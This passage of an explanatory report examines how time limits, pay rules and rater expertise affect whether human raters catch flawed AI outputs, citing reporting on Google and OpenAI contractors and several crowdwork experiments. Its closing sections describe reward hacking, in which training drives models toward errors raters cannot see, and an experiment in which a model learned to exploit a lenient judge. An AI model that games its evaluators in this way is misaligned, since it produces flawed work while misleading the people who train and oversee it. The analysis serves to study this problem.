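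If one correct output is enough to make people relax, a company would have to plant flaws very often to keep its raters alert, and raters would spend paid time on each planted output without producing a new judgment. In this experiment, two in three programs were defective, and participants still missed most of the silent defects. A rater who sees one flaw in a hundred outputs gets far fewer reminders to look for them.

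## How companies set the minutes and the qualifications for a rating task

Planted flaws, breaks and extra minutes all cost money, and a developer pays for them across a very large number of items. The cost of rating one item is

cost per item = hourly rate × minutes / 60 × raters per item

Suppose a developer needs 100,000 judgments, one per item, and can choose between crowdworkers at $20 an hour and domain experts at $105. The wages come to:

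| Raters | 10 minutes per item | 60 minutes per item |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, $20 an hour | $333,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Domain experts, $105 an hour | $1,750,000 | $10,500,000 |

Unhurried experts cost 31.5 times as much as hurried crowdworkers because they are paid 5.25 times as much per hour and take 6 times as long. A developer who can afford either experts or more time, but not both, will pay roughly $2 million either way, so it helps to know whether raters are missing flaws because they lack knowledge or because they lack time.

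Developers often hire raters through other companies, which add their own margin. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google. Some came through staffing agencies and earned about two-thirds of their coworkers' wages after the agencies took their cut. If GlobalLogic spent the same on both groups, it paid $1.50 for each dollar an agency worker received. At that markup, the cheapest option in the table would cost $500,000 and the most expensive $15.75 million, before GlobalLogic's own margin.

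A developer may have a good statistical reason to buy many cheap judgments. The $105 that pays for one expert hour also pays for 31 ten-minute judgments by crowdworkers. Suppose the expert picks the better of two answers 90% of the time, while each crowdworker does so 65% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of the 31 will be right about 96% of the time, more often than the expert. But if an error in one answer is so hard to spot that each crowdworker has only a 40% chance of picking the better one, the majority will be right about 13% of the time. When few items contain such errors, the crowd will still look like the better purchase on any overall measure of accuracy.

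As a compromise, the developer can have crowdworkers rate everything and experts rate a random 5% again. With the figures above, the experts' 5,000 hours add $525,000, for a total of about $858,000. This gives the developer a good estimate of how often crowdworkers miss flaws that experts find. But the other 95,000 judgments still contain such misses, and the reward model will learn from them.

### From an average to a deadline

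Companies can plan rating work using average handling time, a measure familiar from call centers. It is the total time workers spend on a kind of task divided by the number of tasks they complete. A vendor might time a pilot group, multiply the average by the number of items, and use the result to decide how many people to hire and what price to quote.

When a vendor bases its price per item on the average time a rating takes, slow raters cost it money. If the vendor charges $5 for an item, expects it to take 10 minutes, and pays raters $20 an hour, it expects to spend $3.33 on wages and keep $1.67. If the item takes 15 minutes, wages use up the whole $5. The vendor therefore has a reason to make the average a target for each rater, or to set a timer that ends the task when the average time is up.

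The average checking time is a bad limit for each answer because some answers take longer to check than others. Suppose five answers need 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 minutes to check properly, for an average of 10. A rater who has 50 minutes for the set can check all five, but one who has at most 10 minutes for each answer has to stop early on two and can't use the time left over from the other three.

The limit may then look generous in the records. With the 10-minute limit, the recorded average falls to 7.6 minutes because raters can't spend 12 or 20 minutes on an answer. If a manager lowers the limit to 7.6 minutes, a third answer is cut short along with those two, and the average falls again, to about 6.6. The same figures would appear if raters had become more efficient. To tell the difference, the manager would need to give raters answers with known flaws and check whether they still caught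 the flaws that take longest to find.

Hidden errors tend to be in items that take longer to check, such as an answer that quotes a real sentence out of context. A fixed time limit per item therefore makes raters more likely to miss these errors than others, even when the average time allowed is reasonable.

### Three minutes for an answer about anything

The time limits for Google's contract raters are among the few that have become public. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) drew on interviews with six of these raters and on internal documents that workers had shared with Bloomberg. The documents gave deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Some contractors earned as little as $14 an hour, so a three-minute judgment could cost 70 cents in wages.

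Wen and colleagues also gave their readers three minutes. Even before the model was trained with RLHF, those readers approved more than 40% of its wrong answers, although they had the relevant passage on the screen. According to the contractors, Google's raters had to judge answers on subjects from drug doses to state laws without special expertise and often without a text containing the facts.

Under the guidelines, raters had to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, using what they already knew or a "quick web search". They did not need to "perform a rigorous fact check" when rating helpfulness. A rater who followed the rules exactly could therefore approve a plausible false claim. As with the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, more time would have helped only raters who did more than the instructions required.

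The guidelines also let raters excuse some errors they noticed. One sample answer about Michael Jackson dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983, though it came out in 1988. The guidelines described this error as verifiable but minor in the context of the question. A rater who approves the answer has followed the company's instructions, but a check against the facts would count the error as missed. The rule is reasonable for a film date, but raters must decide which errors are minor, which can take expertise. Another example in the same instructions concerned evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

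The short deadlines are documented, but it is less clear how strictly they were enforced. The evidence for automatic warnings comes from workers' statements. Ed Stackhouse, a rater employed by the contractor Appen, said that an AI system flagged workers who took their time. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for all performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

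Google also said some raters who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities instead. That is plausible, since the contractors did not know where the answers came from or what happened to their ratings. But the explanation can't apply to every task, because under the guidelines Alba quotes, raters were supposed to look for inaccurate information.

Other accounts from 2023 put the limits for Google's raters at anywhere from 60 seconds to several minutes. In 2025 the Guardian reported that the limit had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. These figures don't show that raters had more time in 2025 than in 2023, because the tasks may have been very different. A minute can be enough to decide whether an answer is in the right language, while an hour can be short for checking a long report with many sources. The drop from 30 to 15 minutes is more informative. At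 a fixed wage it halves the cost of a judgment, but its effect on the miss rate depends on how many answers took longer than 15 minutes to check, which the limits alone don't show.

### The rule against skipping

Companies can match raters to subjects by testing them, by assigning tasks according to their training, or by letting them decline tasks they don't understand. In December 2024, Google reportedly restricted the option to decline for raters of Gemini, the successor to Bard.

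Under the earlier guidelines, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or math. The new version, which TechCrunch saw, reads, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that raters were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

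Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a specialized cardiology question going to someone without a scientific background. Suppose one answer recommends the wrong dose in a clear list, and the other recommends the right dose in a cluttered paragraph. A rater who understands only the layout will prefer the first. The wrong dose gets a reward or a good mark only if the company later treats this sound judgment of layout as a judgment of the whole answer.

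A Google spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were asked about the parts they understood and could still give useful feedback on things like formatting. Google added that ratings cover style and format as well as content, do not "directly impact" its algorithms, and in aggregate help measure how well its systems work.

The first part of the defense holds if Google separates the ratings by subject and by quality. The raters' notes would make that possible, but Google did not explain in its reply what it does with them. If the notes don't affect how much a rating counts, Google is using uninformed ratings where it would otherwise have none.

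Suppose Google uses the ratings only to compare two versions of Gemini, and not to train a reward model. If it releases the version with the higher ratings, it still favors the one whose errors raters overlook. This effect is weaker than in training, where an optimiser searches for whatever raises the score.

The old rule on skipping had weaknesses too. It worked only if raters knew the limits of their own knowledge, and a rater may feel confident about a medical answer because it sounds familiar. Skipped prompts also had to reach a qualified person eventually, or the company would collect ratings mostly on easy subjects and learn little about the hard ones. One contractor understood skipping as a way to pass a task to someone better suited to it, but it is not publicly known whether GlobalLogic had such people available for each subject.

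Outsiders can't easily tell who is responsible for these choices. In 2023 Google told Bloomberg that its suppliers, as the employers, set workers' pay and hours and assigned their tasks. But Techzine describes the skip rule as a change from Google that GlobalLogic passed on to its workers. If both accounts are right, the client can decide how qualified a rater must be for a given prompt, while the vendor is responsible for working conditions.

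### Fifty dollars an hour to read ChatGPT's answers

By 2026, developers were also buying ratings through expert marketplaces, which recruit people with particular skills and place them on AI projects. One of these marketplaces, Mercor, supplies OpenAI with workers who rate ChatGPT's answers. Some of these workers come to Mercor through a recruitment agency called Crossing Hurdles.

Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, described this work for 404 Media from leaked guides and other internal material. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to do it. A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation and a summary of the user's earlier requests. The contractor summarizes what the user wants, then rates and criticizes a set of answers from ChatGPT.

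Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian account of the same investigation, adds that contractors compare four answers. They must note at least three ways in which the answers match or fail to match the behavior OpenAI wants, and score each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). They pay closer attention to medical, legal and financial answers that cite no sources.

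Neither article gives a time limit, but the steps imply a minimum. If each answer has 300 words and the contractor reads 240 words a minute, reading all four answers takes five minutes. Reading the conversation, writing the summary and explaining the scores take more time, as does any fact-checking. A ten-minute limit would leave almost no time to check facts, while thirty minutes might allow a few searches.

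One contractor in North America reported earning more than $50 an hour. At $50, ten extra minutes of checking cost $8.33, more than a Google rater earning $14 an hour would receive for half an hour. Higher pay for qualified people therefore gives a developer with a fixed budget a stronger reason to limit the time.

Larger projects add to this pressure. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, a document from OpenAI-related work indicated that some projects could involve more than 10,000 contractors. If 10,000 people each worked ten hours a week at $50 an hour, their wages would total $5 million a week. An instruction that added 10% to the time per item would cost another $500,000 a week or reduce the number of ratings. This is only an illustration, since the $50 rate was reported for this project and may not apply to everyone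 on the larger ones.

Requiring contractors to write three remarks discourages instant verdicts, but they could write all three about tone without looking up a single fact. Similarly, they can follow the guidance on missing sources without checking whether the sources given are real. They can see at a glance that a legal answer has no citation, but they have to search to verify one. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, hardly any of the scientists searched to verify citations without a reminder.

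The dashboard could help or hurt the detection of flawed outputs, because contractors who choose their own tasks can pick subjects they know but can also pick whatever looks quick. Google's raters could no longer skip prompts on subjects they didn't know. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether OpenAI reserves medical prompts for people with medical training. Mercor describes its workers as experts hired for their judgment, but an expert in one subject can still encounter prompts about many others.

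Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that some contractors on OpenAI's projects lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, and that reviewers look for unusually quick completion as one sign of it. This puts an informal lower limit on the time per task, though a contractor can meet it by waiting, and it doesn't show that the upper limit is generous.

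### Nearly two hours per review for GDPval

OpenAI has been more open about the experts who judge its GDPval benchmark, which tests models on legal documents, sales forecasts, engineering designs and other work from 44 occupations. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals in each occupation compare unlabeled work by models and by people.

The qualifications were much stricter than for ordinary rating. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. It then found other experts in the same occupations to grade the finished work.

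Graders took over an hour per comparison on average across 220 tasks. When they saw a task for the first time, they spent an average of 109 minutes, according to OpenAI's monitoring software. The professionals estimated that doing the task themselves would take 404 minutes on average, so a first review took a little over a quarter of that time.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the cost of a review at $86 by multiplying the review time by the median wage in each occupation. They did not use the graders' actual pay, which they do not report. The estimate works out to about $47 an hour, slightly less than the rate that one contractor reported for reading ChatGPT conversations. They acknowledge that graders this experienced probably cost more than the median.

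Each model produced three answers to every task, and three graders judged each answer, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At about $47 an hour, grading one model would cost roughly $94,000 if each comparison took an hour, or $170,000 if each took 109 minutes (about $86 per comparison). Grading all seven models in the main comparison would have cost between about $660,000 and $1.2 million. At $86 each, 100,000 training judgments would cost $8.6 million.

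Even with this much time and experience, graders did not always reach the same verdict. They agreed 71% of the time on a measure that gives half credit when one grader sees a tie and the other a winner. Picking winners by coin toss would produce 50% agreement. When other experts re-rated GPT-5's work that had lost to a human's, they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings.

Part of the disagreement must come from taste, because graders also considered structure, style and appearance. GPT-5 lost mainly through formatting errors, which graders can see without spending an hour on the task. The study has no gold labels for individual errors, so it can't measure how many factual mistakes graders missed or how many more they caught because of the extra time.

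Review time strongly affects the case for using a model. GPT-5 finished its work about 90 times faster than a professional. But if a professional must review the result, and redo the task whenever the model's version is worse, the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast as doing the task by hand.

Under the formula behind this result, the process would be about 1.5 times as fast if reviews took 15 minutes instead of 109 and the verdicts stayed the same. If hurried reviewers approved more bad work, the apparent saving would be even larger, because nobody would redo that work. Missed flaws will therefore look like savings to a company that measures only time and cost, until they cause damage. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

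To save money on grading, OpenAI also trained a model to imitate the experts. Its grades agreed with theirs 66% of the time, only five percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other. But agreement was lower for work by OpenAI's more capable models, and a grader that imitates experts can miss the same flaws they do.

### Limits, measurements and what stays private

The public figures on raters' minutes differ in origin, and some are limits while others record the time that people actually took:

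| Work | Minutes per item | Kind of figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot raters, 2023 | As few as 3 | Limit | Internal documents seen by Bloomberg |
| Google's AI raters, 2025 | 30, later 15 | Limit | Press account in the Guardian |
| OpenAI's code reviewers, 2024 | About 50 (median) | Measured | OpenAI's CriticGPT paper |
| OpenAI's GDPval graders, 2025 | 109 (mean, first review of a task) | Measured | OpenAI's GDPval paper |
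| OpenAI's ChatGPT raters, 2026 | Not public | – | – |

The short figures come from leaks and press reports, and the long ones from research papers that OpenAI chose to publish. Both could be accurate but unrepresentative, because workers are more likely to contact a reporter about a three-minute deadline than about a comfortable one, and a company has more reason to describe its careful evaluations than its cheapest ratings. The tasks also differ, and a rater needs much longer to compare two engineering designs than to check an answer about zoo animals.

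The evidence is also too limited to show how common tight limits are. Bloomberg's report relied on six of Google's thousands of contract workers, and several contractors would not give their names for fear of losing their jobs. A union survey can reach more people, but mostly those in contact with the union, and workers with complaints have more reason to answer. Workers who fear for their jobs may stay silent, so a survey could either overstate or understate how common tight limits are. An industry-wide estimate would need a random sample from vendors' lists of workers, and outsiders don't have those lists.

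No major developer appears to publish the time limits for its routine training ratings, or how often raters run out of time. Nor do developers say what share of medical or legal answers goes to raters trained in those subjects, or how much weight a rating gets when the rater admits not understanding the topic. The most useful missing figure is the share of flawed answers that raters miss at a given time limit. A developer could measure it by giving the same flawed answers to raters randomly assigned 5, 15 or 60 minutes.

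Companies could release some of this information with little effort. OpenAI took the GDPval review times from software that was already monitoring the graders. A company that times every task has the same kind of records for its ordinary raters, and could publish the spread of times without revealing any prompts, answers or names.

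## What pay by the task, by the hour and by accuracy does to checking

A rater may not use all the time a company allows, or may need more. The pay rule determines who bears the cost of a slow check. Suppose a rater who spends 10 minutes on each output finds three flaws in every ten outputs, and would find a fourth by spending 15 minutes on each. There is always more work waiting. The rater's hourly earnings depend on the pay rule:

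| Pay rule | 10 minutes per output | 15 minutes per output |
|---|---|---|
| $4 per output | $24 | $16 |
| $24 an hour | $24 | $24 |
| $24 an hour, for at most 10 minutes per output | $24 | $16 |
| $4 per output, plus $20 for finding the fourth flaw | $24 | $24 |
| $4 per output, plus $20 for every flaw found | $60 | $48 |

A rater paid per output earns $8 an hour less by checking carefully. Finding the fourth flaw takes 50 extra minutes, which costs the rater $20 in earnings. Under hourly pay, the company pays that $20, so the rater neither loses nor gains money by checking carefully. A cap on paid time per output makes hourly pay work like pay per output whenever an output needs more time than the cap allows.

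A $20 bonus paid only for finding the fourth flaw makes up for the loss. A bonus for every flaw still rewards hurrying, because a fast rater can find the easy flaws in more outputs. The company therefore has to reward raters for finding most of the flaws in an output, which requires knowing how many there are.

### The same search under three pay rules

In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) compared pay rules on a task that resembles searching for hidden errors. Workers on Mechanical Turk looked at graphs of stars' brightness and marked dips that a passing planet might have caused. The researchers had planted artificial dips in a quarter of the graphs. They randomly assigned 356 workers to three pay rules, with rates meant to produce similar hourly earnings.

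| Pay rule | Hourly earnings | Seconds per graph | Planted dips missed | Marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 cents per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 54.6% | 66.0% |
| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 50.3% | 71.3% |
| 2 cents per mark | $4.80 | 28 | 51.5% | 63.5% |

Workers paid by the minute could have earned money by doing nothing. They were inactive 15% of the time, compared with 10% for the other groups, but they spent longer looking at each graph and missed the fewest dips. Paying by the minute cost about 4.6 cents per graph, roughly 40% more than paying by the graph.

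Workers paid per mark made about 1.9 marks per graph, compared with 1.4 for those paid per graph. They also found more of the hardest dips than the workers paid per graph, who did worst on these, but more of their marks were wrong. Paying raters for each error they report would probably also reduce misses and increase false alarms.

Pay per task can work well when careless work has consequences for the worker. Mao and colleagues cite a car-glass company that became 44% more productive after it switched from hourly pay to pay per windshield, under a policy that discouraged careless work. Raters may not face such consequences, because a customer will notice a leaking windshield but a company may never trace a chatbot's error to the rater who missed it.

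### Higher pay and bonuses for accuracy

Raising the rate per output doesn't remove the reason to hurry. If the rater in the example earned $8 per output instead of $4, checking carefully would lower their earnings by $16 an hour instead of $8.

Experiments that Mason and Watts published in 2009 fit this reasoning. In one, described in The Penn Gazette, people at three pay levels put jumbled traffic-camera pictures back in order. Higher-paid participants did more work but were no more accurate. The Gazette reports that participants were promised a bonus for accuracy, while Mao and colleagues describe a fixed payment per task, which would have given workers no direct financial reason to be more accurate. Mason and Watts also found that workers put in more effort when they had to finish a bundle of tasks to be paid than when they were paid for each task.

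Higher fixed pay can improve quality if workers think they might lose it. For *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) planted 20 spelling errors in an article and had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers look for errors. They offered everyone 50 cents. Some workers also received an unconditional extra dollar, and others received it only if they found 75% of the errors that other workers had found.

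Workers offered a conditional bonus and workers given an unconditional extra dollar both found about 1.3 more errors than workers without extra pay. The conditional bonus cost about 36 cents per additional error, compared with 77 cents for the unconditional dollar, because not everyone earned it.

Ho and colleagues think the unconditional dollar worked because requesters on Mechanical Turk can reject bad work without paying for it. When they guaranteed payment to anyone who found at least one error, workers with no extra pay found 1.5 fewer errors, and those with the unconditional dollar found 1.3 fewer. The guarantee made no significant difference to workers who could earn the conditional bonus.

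The size of the bonus and its conditions also mattered. A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect. A bonus for finding every error that others had found did not significantly improve the work, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers who had to find 25% of the errors found by others did better than workers who had to find five errors, although 25% could never be more than five. Those with the 25% target did not know how many errors there were, so they may have assumed that they needed to find more.

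Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that the size of an accuracy bonus by itself changed neither quality nor effort. According to Ho and colleagues, every group in that experiment was offered a bonus, and the smallest bonus was already four times the base pay. So a very large bonus may add little to a large one, but the experiment doesn't show that bonuses are useless. Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, found that both the level and the structure of pay substantially affected the effort and attention of workers on Mechanical Turk.

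Bonuses helped less in an experiment that also varied the instructions. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people judge whether building entrances in 100 photographs were accessible to wheelchair users. One group received clear rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail. A second received incomplete rules, and a third had only to decide whether a wheelchair user could enter without help. Half the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

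Accuracy was 85.6% with clear rules, 76.8% with incomplete rules and 74.9% with the general question. The bonus raised average accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, but its effect was significant only for people with clear rules. People who could earn the bonus took 27% longer per photograph.

The bonus rewarded improvement only modestly. Someone who is right 75% of the time already has about a 53% chance of getting at least eight of ten answers right. Raising their accuracy to 80% increases that chance to 68% and the expected bonus by 46 pence.

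### Paying for errors the employer already knows about

Paying for accuracy means paying raters to match gold labels. In the wheelchair experiment, a researcher had labeled the photographs using the same rules that one group of participants received. A participant without those rules who accepted a ramp with no handrail could be marked wrong for breaking a rule they had never seen. Part of the benefit of clear rules may therefore come from participants knowing how their answers would be marked.

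A bonus for matching gold labels can discourage raters from reporting errors in model outputs. Suppose the specialists who made the labels caught only 30% of a certain kind of subtle error. A rater who is certain that an answer contains such an error, and knows how often the specialists miss it, has a 30% chance of earning the bonus by flagging the answer and a 70% chance by approving it.

An accuracy bonus can still help find errors that the employer doesn't know about. Raters who can't tell which outputs have gold labels have to read them all carefully, and they may notice other errors. But because the employer can afford gold labels for only some outputs, the bonus for those has to be larger. If the employer checks one ten-output batch in every ten, the bonus in the first example has to rise from $20 to $200 to give the rater the same average gain.

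The company could also let raters explain a flag that contradicts the gold label, and pay them if a specialist agrees. This would reward raters who find flaws the specialists missed, but it would also take more specialist time.

### Paying raters to agree

Companies can avoid the cost of gold labels by paying raters for verdicts that match those of other raters. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) describes an experiment by Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen in which a penalty for disagreement was one of the two most effective incentives. The control group averaged 2.08 correct answers, and the penalty raised that average by almost half an answer.

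Agreement works as a substitute for accuracy when careful people tend to reach the right answer. Hidden errors are different. Suppose a rater earns $1 for giving the same verdict as another, randomly chosen rater, who flags 70% of plain errors but only 20% of disguised ones. A rater who has found the error can expect to earn:

| Error | Flag the answer | Approve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $0.70 | $0.30 |
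| Disguised | $0.20 | $0.80 |

Approving an answer with a disguised error pays four times as much as flagging it. A rater who expects this also has little reason to spend five more minutes looking for such errors.

The rule does the most harm when raters know that an error is hard to see. If easy-to-see and hard-to-see errors are equally common and a rater who finds one can't tell which kind it is, it is probably easy to see. The other rater then has about a 59% chance of flagging it, so the first rater still earns more on average by flagging it. A specialist who realizes that most people would overlook the error earns more on average by not flagging it.

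Paying raters for agreement can also hide flawed answers from the company, because a rater who approves an answer in order to be paid leaves no flag for a specialist to review later. If the rater flags the answer and a majority vote overrules them, the flag stays in the record.

The other successful incentive in the experiment was the "Bayesian Truth Serum", which Boing Boing reports was about as effective as the penalty for disagreement. In this scheme, people give their own answer and also predict what share of others will give each answer. They score well when their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. A simple version of the score is

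score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

If raters predict that 5% will flag an answer and 20% actually do, those who flag it score about 1.39, while those who approve it score about −0.17. The scheme can therefore reward a minority, but the reward depends on what raters predict. If they had correctly predicted that 20% would flag the answer, both groups would score zero.

### What contractors described in 2026

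A few contractors have described working under rules like these, though their accounts do not show how common the behavior is. Bianet interviewed a communications expert it called Victoria, who had worked for a leading AI laboratory through a talent broker. She said the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over.

Going over the time limit is much worse for a rater who loses the pay for the whole task than for one who only goes unpaid for the extra minutes. In the first example, a rater under the harsher rule who took an eleventh minute to check a suspicious claim would lose the full $4. Bianet's account does not make clear whether workers lost all of the pay or only the pay for the extra time.

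Victoria also said that the project's workforce had tripled and that new tasks disappeared within seconds. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks, and she was not paid for waiting. A rater paid per task loses less income by taking longer when there is no other work. But a rater still checking one answer may miss the next task, so competition for tasks can bring back the pressure to hurry.

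*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on a survey of 160 workers in the United States, suggests that other workers also face some of these conditions. More than half of those given an estimated time for a task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 30% of respondents were paid when no tasks were available.

Raters can also save time by having a language model do the rating. One contractor told Cox that they had used AI because they needed "a little boost", and shared what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor said its contracts forbid contractors to use language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes contractors once it confirms they have done so.

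Gold labels may not catch these raters, because a model can answer many of the test items correctly. If the rater's model misses the same errors as the model being rated, the company pays for human judgment but the errors go undetected. According to internal instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers are told not to use AI detection tools, which are described as unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work. They are also told not to reveal what made them suspicious.

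Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, said they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage training. International Business Times quotes them as saying it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". They doubted that their choices made much difference because hundreds of others rated answers too.

A small number of random ratings weakens the training signal without reversing it. If honest raters prefer the sound answer 80% of the time and one rating in ten is random, the share of all ratings that favor the sound answer falls to 77%. If one rater in ten deliberately reverses their own judgment instead, it falls to 74%. When the error is hidden, such a rater might help by accident, because picking the answer that looks worse will sometimes mean rejecting a convincing wrong answer that honest raters prefer.

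Test items would quickly expose the random choices. Someone who guesses on 20 pairs with obvious answers has less than a 1% chance of getting at least 16 right. But a saboteur who recognizes the test items can answer them correctly and choose badly on the rest.

### When effort is not what is missing

Bonuses did not help with every task Ho and colleagues tested. Workers who transcribed handwriting were already 95.2% accurate without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. Those who transcribed recordings of people with heavy accents were only 75.4% accurate, but one-dollar bonuses did not improve their work either, probably because they could not make out the words however hard they listened.

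The researchers suggest running a small trial with fixed pay to see whether people who take longer do better. In the spelling task, each additional minute was associated with finding 0.42 more errors, while in the transcription tasks time and accuracy were not significantly related. This was only a correlation, but the bonus helped in the tasks where people who worked longer got better results.

The trial has to give raters enough time to read. Under Parrish and colleagues' 90-second limit, slower readers were no more accurate than faster ones, although most people can answer such questions once they have finished the story. A bonus can't make raters that accurate while the limit stays at 90 seconds.

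Wen and colleagues' evaluators already earned more for correct verdicts and used nearly all of their time, but still approved many wrong answers, so higher pay for the same few minutes would probably have changed little. Most of the scientists who overlooked invented references in answers about their own papers did not think to check, so an instruction to look up every reference might help them more than a bonus. In Laux and colleagues' experiment, clear rules raised measured accuracy much more than the bonus did, and added only 15% to the time per photograph.

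## Whether expert or slower rating removes the reward for hidden errors

Domain experts who can take as long as they want and are paid for being right will approve fewer flawed answers than hurried crowdworkers. But a model trained on the experts' ratings may not make fewer hidden errors, because training changes the answers that raters see.

### Two predictions

One view treats a rating as evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is correct or breaks a rule. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds this view in early work at Anthropic and DeepMind, and suggests that it calls for choosing raters for their expertise. Better-informed raters give better evidence, and as they catch more flaws, a correct answer becomes the surest way to win approval. Wen and colleagues' control run supports this view. It rewarded only correct outputs, and misses rose far less than in the main runs.

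The opposing view is that every rater overlooks something and training will exploit it. Wen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which implies that human approval becomes a less accurate measure once training optimizes for it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalized the idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a substitute for the true reward "hackable" if some change in behavior would raise the substitute and lower the true reward.

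Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms but earns a reward only for the attic and the bedroom. If it either cleans a room or doesn't, it can never earn more by cleaning fewer rooms. But if it can also act at random, a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns more than one that always cleans only the kitchen, though it does half as much cleaning. They prove that when a system can mix its behaviors in any proportion, every substitute reward is hackable unless it ranks all behaviors as the true reward does or gives them all the same score.

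The proof shows that a harmful change exists, not that training will find it, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, in which hacking occurs only if training lowers the true reward below its starting level. By that definition, the models in Wen and colleagues' main runs were not hacking, because they stayed about as correct as before, but people became much worse at spotting their errors. A developer therefore has to ask both how many flawed answers remain after training and how hard they are to find.

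### An illustrative model of checking time

A simple model with invented numbers shows how both predictions could be partly right. Suppose a rater finds a flaw within t minutes with probability

P(found) = 1 − e^(−λt)

The rate λ depends on the flaw and on the rater's knowledge. It is high for an obvious contradiction and zero for an error the rater could never recognize.

| Kind of flaw | λ | Found in 3 minutes | Found in 30 minutes |
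|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 78% | Nearly 100% |
| Subtle | 0.05 | 14% | 78% |
| Invisible to this rater | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If 80% of the flaws are plain, 15% subtle and 5% invisible, raters catch 64% of them in three minutes and 92% in thirty. But if training shifts the mix to 10% plain, 40% subtle and 50% invisible, raters catch only 41% in thirty minutes, and more time cannot help them find the invisible half. An expert who knows enough that the invisible flaws are only subtle to them would catch 80% of the new mix in thirty minutes, but only 20% in three.

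To see how the mix might shift, suppose that each round of training makes the model repeat its answers in proportion to how often raters approved them. On questions that the model cannot answer correctly, every answer is flawed, and the shares of plain, subtle and invisible flaws change as follows:

| Rounds of training | 3-minute checks | 30-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 / 15 / 5 | 80 / 15 / 5 |
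| 1 | 50 / 36 / 14 | 0 / 40 / 60 |
| 2 | 20 / 55 / 25 | 0 / 13 / 87 |
| 3 | 6 / 62 / 32 | 0 / 3 / 97 |

Slower checking makes the invisible flaws take over sooner, because the other kinds stop earning approval.

The result is much better when the model can sometimes answer correctly. Suppose that 40% of its answers are correct at the start, that raters approve all of these, and that the flawed answers have the original mix of flaws. After three rounds, 81% of answers are correct with three-minute checks and 93% with thirty-minute checks. But nearly all of the remaining 7% have invisible flaws, which further rounds will not remove because raters approve these answers as often as correct ones.

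Raters who reject some correct answers can make this worse. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, random errors only weaken the training signal, by a factor of

1 − miss rate − false alarm rate

A systematic error depends on some property of the answer, so a model can learn to trigger it. If raters reject 10% of correct answers because the answers look odd, but approve every answer whose flaw they can't see, the factor for those flaws is 1 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1. Because this is negative, training favors the flawed answers over the correct ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes arithmetic experiments in which systematic false approvals, unlike random ones, made training stall below its best result or collapse.

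Raters could also reward the model for admitting that it doesn't know. If an approved answer earns 1 point, an admission has to earn more than the miss rate to be a better choice than a flawed answer. With thirty-minute checks, 0.23 points would be enough to discourage answers with subtle flaws, but no reward below a full point would discourage answers with invisible ones.

### Hard problems and easy problems

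Experiments with language models as judges offer a partial test, since researchers can do dozens of training runs without paying human raters. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on math problems. The judges compared its answers with a reference but sometimes accepted short strings that contained no solution. The model almost never wrote such strings on its own, so the researchers first trained it to produce them at controlled rates.

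They then compared hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, with easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the model came to exploit the judge on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse.

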